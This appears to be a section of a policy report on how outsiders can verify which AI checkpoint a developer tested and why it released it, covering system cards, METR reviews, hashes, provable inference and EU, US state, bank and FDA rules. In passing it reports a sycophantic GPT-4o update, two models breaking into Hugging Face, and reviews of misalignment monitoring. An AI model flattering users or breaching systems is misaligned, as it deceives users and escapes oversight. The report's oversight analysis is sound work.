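An auditor here means anyone outside the developer who checks its claims about a model. Auditors can often confirm that a test took place and what the model scored. To work out what the score means for the product people use, they need answers to four more questions, and two of the answers depend on why the developer chose that checkpoint.

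| Question | What would answer it | Does it require the selection rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the released one? | Proof that both have the same parameters | No |
| Do results from an earlier checkpoint carry over? | Scores for both checkpoints on some of the same tests | No, though it helps to know why the developer preferred the later one |
| Did the developer also use the reported tests to choose? | The selection rule and the date of each test | Yes |
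| Did the developer accept a fault it knew about? | The alternatives, and what each would have cost | Yes |

An auditor cannot tell from a score whether the developer also used the test to reject checkpoints, which would make a pass weaker evidence.

An auditor may know about a fault without knowing whether the developer could have avoided it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had got worse in some ways at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and said it was working on a fix in training for future releases. Anthropic therefore released the model knowing about the problem. If every candidate had the same weakness, its only other options were to delay the launch or train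 further. If an earlier checkpoint handled these conversations better, Anthropic preferred something else about the one it released, and an auditor would want to know what that was.

### The two checkpoints in the o1 system card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 partly on the basis of tests of a different checkpoint. The original system card (OpenAI, 2024) lists two checkpoints, a "near-final" one and the one released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI tested the released checkpoint for problems such as harmful answers and made-up facts. But outside red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, worked with the near-final one. OpenAI also used the near-final checkpoint for tests under its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, so the evidence that o1 met this condition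 came from a checkpoint OpenAI did not release.

OpenAI thought the results still applied because the later checkpoint had the same base model, with what OpenAI described as incremental improvements in following instructions and formatting answers. Many developers explain less than this. These facts make a large jump in dangerous knowledge unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about what the model can do with its knowledge. A model that follows instructions more reliably may also be better at finishing a long task, including a dangerous one.

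The obvious way to check whether earlier test results apply to the released checkpoint is to repeat the tests on it. That is easy when a program grades them, but red teaming can take experts weeks. Instead of repeating the red teaming, a developer could run the automated tests on both checkpoints, show that the scores barely changed, and show from earlier models that those scores track the experts' findings.

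Suppose both checkpoints attempt 100 automated tasks, and the near-final one solves 40 while the released one solves 42. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so the released checkpoint could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, the range shrinks to between 1 point worse and 5 points better. Whether that is precise enough depends on how close the near-final checkpoint came to the danger threshold. A gain of 8 points would put a model over the threshold if it started 5 points below, but not if it started 30 points below.

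To explain why the frontier results carried over, OpenAI described the changes to the model and stated its conclusion, but gave no comparison of this kind. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested what OpenAI calls "a version of the o1 model", which could have been either checkpoint or a different one.

For a later model, o3-mini, OpenAI reused far fewer results from earlier checkpoints. Only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges were done on a near-final checkpoint, and all other results came from the launched model. This was sensible, since the tests OpenAI did not repeat were the ones that need people.

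In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the earlier card largely did not test the released o1, and considered this unacceptable for a model that pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. The blogger also complained that o1's scores on the Preparedness tests were unreasonably poor even for a weaker checkpoint, which suggests that the testers had failed to bring out its full ability. Comparing checkpoints would address only the first complaint. If the tests underrate both checkpoints by the same amount, their scores will match and both will be too low.

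### A "representative" version of Claude

Anthropic's case is more complicated because the version it tested differed from the released one in two ways. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, it ran its chemical and biological weapons tests on several checkpoints.

| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Red teaming by experts and others | Generally an earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests about known biological weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only version |
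| Automated tests about novel biological weapons | The final version |

Anthropic does not explain why it used an earlier version for these tests, but human trials take time and the final checkpoint may not have existed when they began.

In the passage on red teaming, Anthropic calls this version "earlier (but representative)". It bases this on its judgment that the version's occasional refusals did not significantly affect the conclusions, but it gives no scores there for the earlier and final versions on the same test. The card is also inconsistent about which version produced the scores. Its summary of findings attributes all the evaluations in the section to the final snapshot, but two pages later Anthropic explains that several came from the earlier one.

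For known weapons the gap hardly matters, because Anthropic already treats the model as if it could help someone make them. It matters more for the verdict on novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts such a project would need, based on weaknesses such as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgment and overconfidence. The red teamers documented several of these weaknesses in the earlier helpful-only version, including guessed figures, errors of scale and designs that were much the same whatever they asked for. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1, but it acknowledges that they "may be more pronounced" in the version the red teamers used.

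If so, the released model is better than the tested one at the things the verdict depends on, and the test results would make it look safer than it is. The verdict could still be right, because the automated tests on novel weapons used the final version and Anthropic restricts access to the riskiest biology research anyway.

Anthropic could support the word "representative" fairly easily. It has already run two automated tests on the final version, one of which compares the model with 57 human participants at designing RNA sequences, and it could run both on the red teamers' version to compare the two. It could also make a helpful-only version of the final checkpoint and have a few of the same experts repeat their sessions without knowing which version they had. A few sessions could rule out only a large difference, because experts' ratings vary. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos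 5.1 as equal to its predecessor, while a third gave it a score of 0.

An auditor could do all of this without knowing why Anthropic chose its final checkpoint, but knowing the reason would help them decide where to look. If Anthropic chose it because it was better calibrated, the red teamers' findings about calibration would be out of date, and an auditor would want new red-teaming sessions before relying on those findings.

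### What METR could conclude from a private report

Some outside reviewers see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because their only evidence was the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed.

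Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had private access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

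Checkpoint history could have influenced this verdict only if Anthropic had written about it in the report. In the public version, no heading in the misalignment chapter mentions the choice between checkpoints. In the closest section, which is about four pages long, Anthropic argues that its training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that nobody has noticed.

The missing history probably did little harm to METR's main conclusion. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, other checkpoints from late in the same run are probably too weak as well, so it matters little which one the developer picked or why. But that argument weakens as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage, the case for releasing it has to rest on evidence that it is well behaved, and then it matters a lot how many candidates the developer rejected and which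 tests they failed.

### Fingerprints of the parameters

Several kinds of record would help an auditor, whatever the law requires. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single model parameter changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of the model it tested and later that of the model it serves, anyone can check whether they match.

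Hashing takes little compute. A model the size of SK Telecom's A.X K2, with 688 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which a computer processing a gigabyte per second could hash in 23 minutes. No one can learn anything useful about the parameters from the hash. Developers often round a model's parameters to make it run faster, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically, so they would have to hash the rounded file too and record how they made it.

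An auditor who finds a matching hash must still trust that the developer hashed the file it runs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to remove the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to one model, which works like a hash, and supplies a mathematical proof that a given response came from that model. The prototype, FlashProve, keeps the model's parameters secret. An evaluator who collected proofs during testing could later check whether customers' responses matched the same commitment.

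Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, the model that Meta released while advertising a different version's ranking. Committing to the parameters takes about 39 minutes. After that, a response with its proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as one without. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

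Proving every response at that price is out of the question, but an auditor would only need a sample. Suppose a provider secretly sends a share x of requests to another model, and the auditor demands proofs for n responses chosen at random after the provider has sent them. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

$$1-(1-x)^n$$

If x is 1%, 300 proofs give a 95% chance. At the speed Pogorelec reports, one graphics processor could produce them in about 47 minutes, and the auditor could check them in an hour and a half. The provider would have to keep the information needed to prove an old response. FlashProve is still a prototype and comes with no promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match.

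Hashes and proofs establish which model a developer tested and which it serves, but they don't make it any harder for the developer to invent a reason afterwards for choosing that model.

### A log of candidates, and a rule written first

A candidate log would list every checkpoint that the developer considered, with its hash, the tests run on it, the scores and the dates. The developer already has nearly all of this, so the main work is recording it consistently. With the dates, an auditor can tell whether a safety test could have influenced the choice. A test that the developer ran on ten checkpoints the day before choosing one could have, but a test run only on the chosen checkpoint could not have favoured it over the others.

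The developer can keep the log private to protect trade secrets and still make any rewriting detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. The developer deposits the latest hash with an outsider every week. If it later edits an entry from March, the log will no longer match the hashes it deposited in April.

An auditor who checks only the log will miss tests that the developer never recorded, but could look for them by comparing the log with records of computer use, since testing a large model leaves traces there. Even an honest log does not reveal the developer's motive. As in the invented example of four checkpoints, a developer could find a defensible rule that selects the checkpoint it already prefers and say it had used that rule all along, and the log would support the claim.

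A developer can solve this problem by writing its rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance and publishing a hash of the rule before training starts. The hash lets the developer prove later that the rule already existed, without revealing it now. Before hashing the text, the developer adds a long random number, so that nobody can guess the rule and check the guess. Afterwards it shows the auditor the text and the number. Kumaresan and colleagues could have done this for Agaram 2.5B with almost no effort, and readers would not have had to take their word that the rule came first.

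A developer could cheat in two ways. It could publish the hashes of four rules and later reveal only the one that picks its favourite checkpoint, so the auditor has to insist on a single rule for each run or on seeing all of them. It could also write a rule so vague that any checkpoint satisfies it. The auditor can test for this by giving the rule and the log to someone who does not know which checkpoint the developer released. If that person picks a different checkpoint, or cannot pick one, the rule did not determine the choice.

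Developers sometimes have good reasons to break their own rule for choosing a checkpoint, such as when testers notice a fault that no test covers. A dated note written before the release would record the exception. An explanation that first appears after a public complaint deserves much less trust.

### Keeping the rejected checkpoints

Scores in a log can be wrong, and new tests appear after a release. An auditor who has the rejected checkpoints can repeat the old tests and run the new ones. Storing ten checkpoints of a model the size of A.X K2 takes about 14 terabytes, which would cost about $3,300 a year at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Running them costs more, but an auditor might need to test only the runner-up.

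Retesting the rejected checkpoints is a good way to check whether a developer invented its reason, if that reason is a factual claim. With the rejected checkpoints of Paritok-4B and the four workload tests, for example, an auditor could find out whether step 2,000 was the only checkpoint to pass all four. Retesting is less useful when the reason is about priorities. If a developer says it valued safety more than speed, retesting can show that the released checkpoint was safer and slower than the rejected ones, but not that the developer chose it for that reason.

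A developer could also delete an embarrassing checkpoint. The log would still contain its hash, so the auditor would at least know that a file was missing. Security is a more serious objection, because any stored copy could be stolen, and a developer may have rejected a checkpoint because it was too willing to help with dangerous requests. The auditor should probably test such a checkpoint on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy.

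### Confidential access

The messages that staff sent each other at the time of the decision are better than any of these records at exposing a reason written afterwards. Reporters compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update with what employees remembered. An auditor with access to internal messages could check any explanation against them, without waiting for a scandal. The auditor would need the original messages, because a summary that the developer prepares for the audit is also written afterwards.

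Access varies a lot between reviews. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one member of staff. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It presented this as an alternative to publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive information.

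In November, METR published two results that drew on deeper access, both about AI's role in speeding up AI research. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor with this much access can evidently disagree publicly with the developer on an important point.

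The public cannot always check the disagreement, though. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and could share its main conclusions freely. But some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

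An audit of a checkpoint choice should run into this problem less often. Without revealing how the developer trained the model, an auditor could report, for example, that the developer compared 12 checkpoints, followed, with one exception, a rule it had deposited before training, and used three of its nine published safety tests to choose.

The auditor's conclusions can also change, and a reader should be able to see how. When Anthropic planned to revise its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A developer could likewise keep the first version of its selection rationale and date every change.

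## Do laws and official codes require the reason to be recorded or published?

None of the laws and official codes discussed here explicitly requires a developer to explain why it released one checkpoint and not another. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to record the reasons for their "key design choices", which may include the choice of checkpoint. Even so, a developer would have to show that record only to regulators who ask for it.

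A developer may have to keep a record without having to share it. It may have to show some documents to a regulator but not to the companies that build products on its model, and give others to those companies but not to the public.

### What the AI Act requires developers to write down

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents. Developers must describe the model's design and training process, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what they designed the model to optimise for. The quotation comes from a pre-publication text of May 2024, but the wording is the same in the published Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

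This documentation duty doesn't apply to every developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt under certain conditions, but not if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

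These rules probably don't apply to the developers who have explained their choices most fully. The $13,900 spent on Agaram 2.5B and its predecessor would buy about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold, assuming a processor that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Paritok-4B does one narrow job, and the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, using the common estimate of six per parameter per token. That makes it a general-purpose model, but it probably qualifies for the exemption because it is open.

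### The "decision rationale" field

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign its transparency chapter commit to documenting their models and keeping the documents current, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The chapter's *Model Documentation Form* has a "Decision rationale" field, where the developer describes how and why it made its key design choices in training, in a recommended 200 words.

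The form specifies who may see each field.

| Field | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main steps and design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It sees the fields intended for it only after making a request that states a legal basis and a purpose, and it may request only what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Both must keep the information confidential and protect trade secrets.

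Developers should give companies that build on their model the documentation fields meant for them, without waiting for a request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer has 14 days to provide the necessary documentation, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The Code only recommends releasing documentation to the public, so people who use a chatbot have no right to any of these fields.

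The form's authenticity field is less useful for a model that customers can reach only over the internet. A developer that distributes a model as a file can give the file's hash. For an online service, the form's example is a web address, and the developer can replace the checkpoint behind that address without changing the address.

### Is the choice of checkpoint a key design choice?

Neither Annex XI nor the form mentions checkpoints, so the answer depends on how broadly one reads "key design choices".

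The best argument that the phrase covers checkpoints comes from an example in the form, which describes a model pretrained for one epoch and then post-trained on human preferences for 10. Developers, then, should evidently describe how long they trained a model. If one developer stops a run after six epochs, and another lets an identical run continue to 10 but releases the checkpoint from the sixth, both release the same parameters. It would be odd to require only the first to explain why it chose six epochs.

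The requirement to describe what the model is designed to optimise for also suggests that developers have to describe their rule for selecting a checkpoint, because that rule is part of what they were aiming for. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest chat score is optimising for chat, whatever the training process rewarded. In the invented example of four checkpoints, the selection rule determined whether the product was the best at mathematics or the most likely to refuse dangerous requests.

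On the other side, "design" normally refers to decisions about how to make something. A developer that picks from finished checkpoints is choosing between products of one design, as a factory inspector chooses which items to ship. The word "key" must also exclude some choices. A developer may compare hundreds of checkpoints over several stages of training, and nobody could explain all those comparisons in 200 words. Some of the differences are trivial. For example, the number of passages on which Paritok-4B agreed with the teacher differed by only one between steps 2,000 and 2,200. A developer that always keeps the last checkpoint may also reasonably say it made no separate choice.

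The argument for including checkpoints is stronger when the choice changes how the model behaves. Wen and colleagues post-trained two checkpoints and got such different levels of safety that a choice between them is hard to call minor. A choice between two late checkpoints with nearly identical scores probably isn't "key". But under this reading, the developer decides which of its choices are important enough to document, and a regulator who sees only the released model cannot easily tell whether the developer left one out.

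The Commission's guidelines on scope do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, a developer that leaves checkpoints out of the field has a reasonable defence.

Even a developer that accepts the broad reading could write very little. "We chose the checkpoint with the best balance of performance and safety" is a rationale of sorts, although it gives no alternatives, scores or rule. The 200-word recommendation leaves room for more detail. A developer could write: "We compared the last five checkpoints of the final run. Four met our minimum safety score. We released the one with the highest average on twelve tests. The head of research approved it." These 33 words cover the alternatives, the rule and the decision-maker.

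### Records about severe risks

Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, and the Code has a separate chapter on how to meet them. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what developers must send the AI Office in a "Model Report" by the time they release a model. This report does not depend on a request, although the AI Office may let a developer deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. It includes:

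- a description of every version on the market or in use, or about to be, with the differences in risk between them;
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, with safety margins;
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, including any influence from outsiders;
- the results of all relevant tests, with comparisons across versions.

The account of the decision comes close to a selection rationale, but it covers whether to release the model, not which checkpoint to release. A developer could explain in detail that a committee reviewed the risks and approved the launch, and never mention another candidate. The description of versions covers only those on the market or in use, so it includes a helpful-only version that staff use for testing but leaves out a rejected checkpoint that nobody uses.

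Developers must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and reduction of severe risks, and show them to the AI Office on request. Whether this covers the choice of a checkpoint depends on the developer's reason for it. Rejecting a checkpoint because it gave too much help with biological weapons is a decision about reducing risk and belongs in the record, but rejecting one because users found it dull does not. The answer is less clear when two checkpoints both pass the developer's danger tests and it releases the riskier one because it is better at coding. The developer could argue that this decision was commercial, but it affected the level of risk, so the better reading is that the developer should record it.

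Another duty could give the AI Office evidence about the checkpoints a developer did not release. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to run lighter tests throughout development, at points that may depend on elapsed time, computing used or the stage of training. Developers must keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office could sometimes learn from these records that an earlier checkpoint had scored better for safety, but the records would not include results for a checkpoint that fell between two testing points.

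The rules for test quality do not directly address selection bias. The chapter's examples of good practice include measuring statistical significance and keeping test questions out of the training data, but none covers whether developers may use those questions to choose between checkpoints.

The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary must describe the risk results and safeguards at a high level. A developer could omit everything about its other candidate checkpoints and still meet this requirement.

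### High-risk systems

The Act has separate documentation rules for systems in sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or controlling access to education. The European Commission's *Annex 4* contains nearly the same phrase about key design choices and their rationale. It also requires providers to describe "the decisions about any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness.

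The case for documenting the choice of checkpoint is stronger for a system that ranks job applicants than for a general-purpose model. Suppose one checkpoint of such a system agrees with expert recruiters 90% of the time, but its rankings change when applicants reword their CVs. A later checkpoint agrees 88% of the time, and its rankings are much more stable. Whichever the company releases, it is trading accuracy against robustness and should record why, even if it does not consider the choice of checkpoint part of the design.

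A company that builds its system on someone else's general-purpose model must document its own choices, but it has no right to see the reasons for the model developer's decisions. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists what such companies receive, starts with the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses.

These rules do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

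### Enforcement in December 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. Developers' documentation duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The limit is the higher of the two figures. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

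According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it order corrective measures. It is less clear whether the Office could use Article 92 to test a rejected checkpoint. The Commission treats development before release as part of the same model's life, so it could argue for access, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

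The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, interprets the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have drafted their documentation already.

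Developers probably won't be fined any time soon for leaving out a sentence about checkpoints. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes how the AI Office talks to companies first and uses formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

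A duty to answer requests also works only if the regulator knows what to ask for. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A regulator that learns of a break-in this way is unlikely to discover by itself that a developer passed over a safer checkpoint.

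### When a changed model needs a new report

In the EU, the consequences of changing a model depend on who changes it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the Commission treats everything the original developer does after starting a large pretraining run, including fine-tuning and work done after release, as part of the same model's life, and never as producing a new model.

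Other companies that modify the model face a threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers themselves if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where C is the amount of computing used in training. If the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an outside company crosses the line at 10<sup>25</sup>. It then has to document only its own changes and any new training data. The original developer could spend twice that on further training and would still have the same model, with documentation to update.

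Under this approach, "model" covers much more than a checkpoint. Samwald and colleagues likewise allow one model to have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. But they require a developer to update the Model Report for a model with systemic risk if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before customers get the new version.

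OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update before this Code existed. Under the Code, a developer in the same position would have to consider whether a stronger tendency to flatter people was a material change. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so such a developer would probably not realise that it had to consider this.

California and New York base their rules on the size of the change, not on who made it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

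The law firm ZwillGen lists the required contents as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require any developer to compare the released version with other candidates.

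Developers mostly decide for themselves how large a change must be to count as a substantial modification. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a California Legislature analysis of the bill says they must also comply with it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the framework has to cover any criteria that trigger required disclosures. A company could therefore decide that a version is substantially modified only if it gains 10 points on a test of dangerous abilities. Readers would at least know the criterion and could complain if the company ignored it.

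SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to DLA Piper (2025), which adds that the law does not define "material modification". Suppose a framework requires models to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests. Lowering that minimum to 85% would probably require a published justification, but replacing a checkpoint that refuses 99% of them with one that refuses 91% would not, because the framework stays the same.

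New York's RAISE Act will be very similar to California's law. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same computing threshold as California's and a similar trigger for a transparency report. A large developer's framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

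IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can adopt rules to implement the Act. The office could perhaps define "substantially modified" more precisely, which would give developers less discretion over what counts.

### Banks and medical devices

Banks use statistical models to set prices, detect fraud and estimate losses, and a badly chosen model can lose them money. Supervisors' guidance to banks, issued in 2011 and known as SR 11-7, called for documented evidence in support of all model choices and treated comparison with alternative approaches as fundamental to sound development. For a neural network, those choices would naturally include which checkpoint to use.

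US regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that they rescinded it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is looser. Reviewers still assess and document "key modeling choices", assumptions and qualitative judgments, and testing may include comparing alternative methods. The guidance also keeps "effective challenge", in which the model is criticised by experts who are independent of its developers and influential enough to force changes.

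A checkpoint choice would benefit from that kind of challenge, because an independent reviewer could ask to see the runner-up checkpoint. But the guidance is explicitly unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to request information on such models, so the exclusion may not last.

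The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, asks for more specific information. Its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that manufacturers describe how they trained a model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to produce an equivalent one. If a manufacturer evaluated its model on tuning data, the FDA's term for a validation set, it should report the measures it used and the results. It should also explain how it set any decision thresholds.

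The draft also says manufacturers should describe any differences between the version they tested and the version they release, and assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness. The FDA also wants assurance that nobody has adjusted the model "opportunistically in light of the test data" without the agency's agreement. A manufacturer that tests five checkpoints on its final clinical dataset and submits the best score would be doing much the same thing.

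This comes closer than any of the other texts to addressing selection bias. It is still a draft of non-binding recommendations, and the manufacturer shares most of the information with the FDA, not the public. But the FDA reads that information before deciding whether the device can be sold, whereas the AI Office sees a decision rationale only if it asks for one.

### A developer swaps in a later checkpoint

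This example uses an invented developer with annual revenue of $2 billion. It used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, sells access to it in the EU, California and New York, and has signed the EU's Code. In October 2026 it released the checkpoint from step 2,000 of its final reinforcement-learning run, then continued the run. On 15 January 2027 it switches customers to the checkpoint from step 2,600, under the same product name. The new checkpoint solves 84% of a set of coding problems, up from 79%, and refuses 95% of dangerous requests, down from 97%. The example assumes that the rules have not changed since December 2026.

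In the EU this still counts as the same model, however much computing the extra 600 steps took. The developer has to update its documentation, including the training time and the total computing. It should explain the swap under "Decision rationale" if the choice counts as a key design choice, which is easier to argue here than usual because the developer decided to train for longer as well as to release a different file. Companies that build on the model should receive updates to the fields meant for them, which do not include the reason.

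The Code's safety chapter requires a judgment about whether the change is material. The developer could describe it as only a two-point fall in refusals, while a critic could say that the model now goes along with two-thirds more dangerous requests, 5% instead of 3%. If the change undermines the original safety justification, the developer has to complete a new risk assessment and update its Model Report before the switch, then give the AI Office access within five business days. The updated report must include a log of how and why the report itself changed, but this may not explain why the developer preferred the checkpoint from step 2,600.

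If the change is not material, the developer can wait to report it. If the model is among its most capable, the developer must still send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, so the new version would appear in one by April 2027 unless an exception applies.

In California and New York, the developer checks its own published framework to see whether the switch requires a new report. If the framework defines a substantial modification as a 10-point gain in dangerous abilities, and step 2,600 gained 3 points, no new report is needed. If the framework sets the bar low enough for a 3-point gain to count, the developer must publish a report by 15 January with the new release date and an updated summary of its risk assessments. Either way, it doesn't have to mention step 2,000's higher refusal rate as a reason to have kept the old checkpoint.

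A hospital supplier that uses the model in a medical device would face closer scrutiny. If it had tested its device with step 2,000, the FDA's draft would call for a description of what changed and how that could affect patients. A significant change can require a new application. The supplier may avoid one if the FDA has already approved a plan stating which future changes the manufacturer will make and how it will test them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers this option. Such a plan is similar to a selection rule written before the results are known.

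A bank could use the new checkpoint in a customer chatbot without falling under the model guidance. But if it swapped checkpoints in a neural network that detects fraud, the guidance would encourage it to document the choice and have independent experts review it.

| Rules | Record the reason? | Show it to a regulator? | Tell customers? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | If it is a key design choice | On request | No | No |
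| EU Code, safety chapter | If it is a key decision about severe risks | On request | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | If it is a key design choice or a relevant trade-off | On request | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| US bank guidance | Encouraged for key modelling choices, but not for generative AI | No specific duty | No | No |
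| FDA draft guidance | Encouraged, through tuning results and differences between versions | In the application | No | No |

The developer's motive could change the answer in the second row. Suppose it switched because staff found in December that the step 2,000 checkpoint would explain how to culture a dangerous virus and the step 2,600 checkpoint would not. The swap is a safety measure, so the developer has to record the decision and be ready to show it to the AI Office. If it switched only because customers wanted better code, it could leave that reason out of its safety records, even though the new checkpoint refuses fewer dangerous requests.
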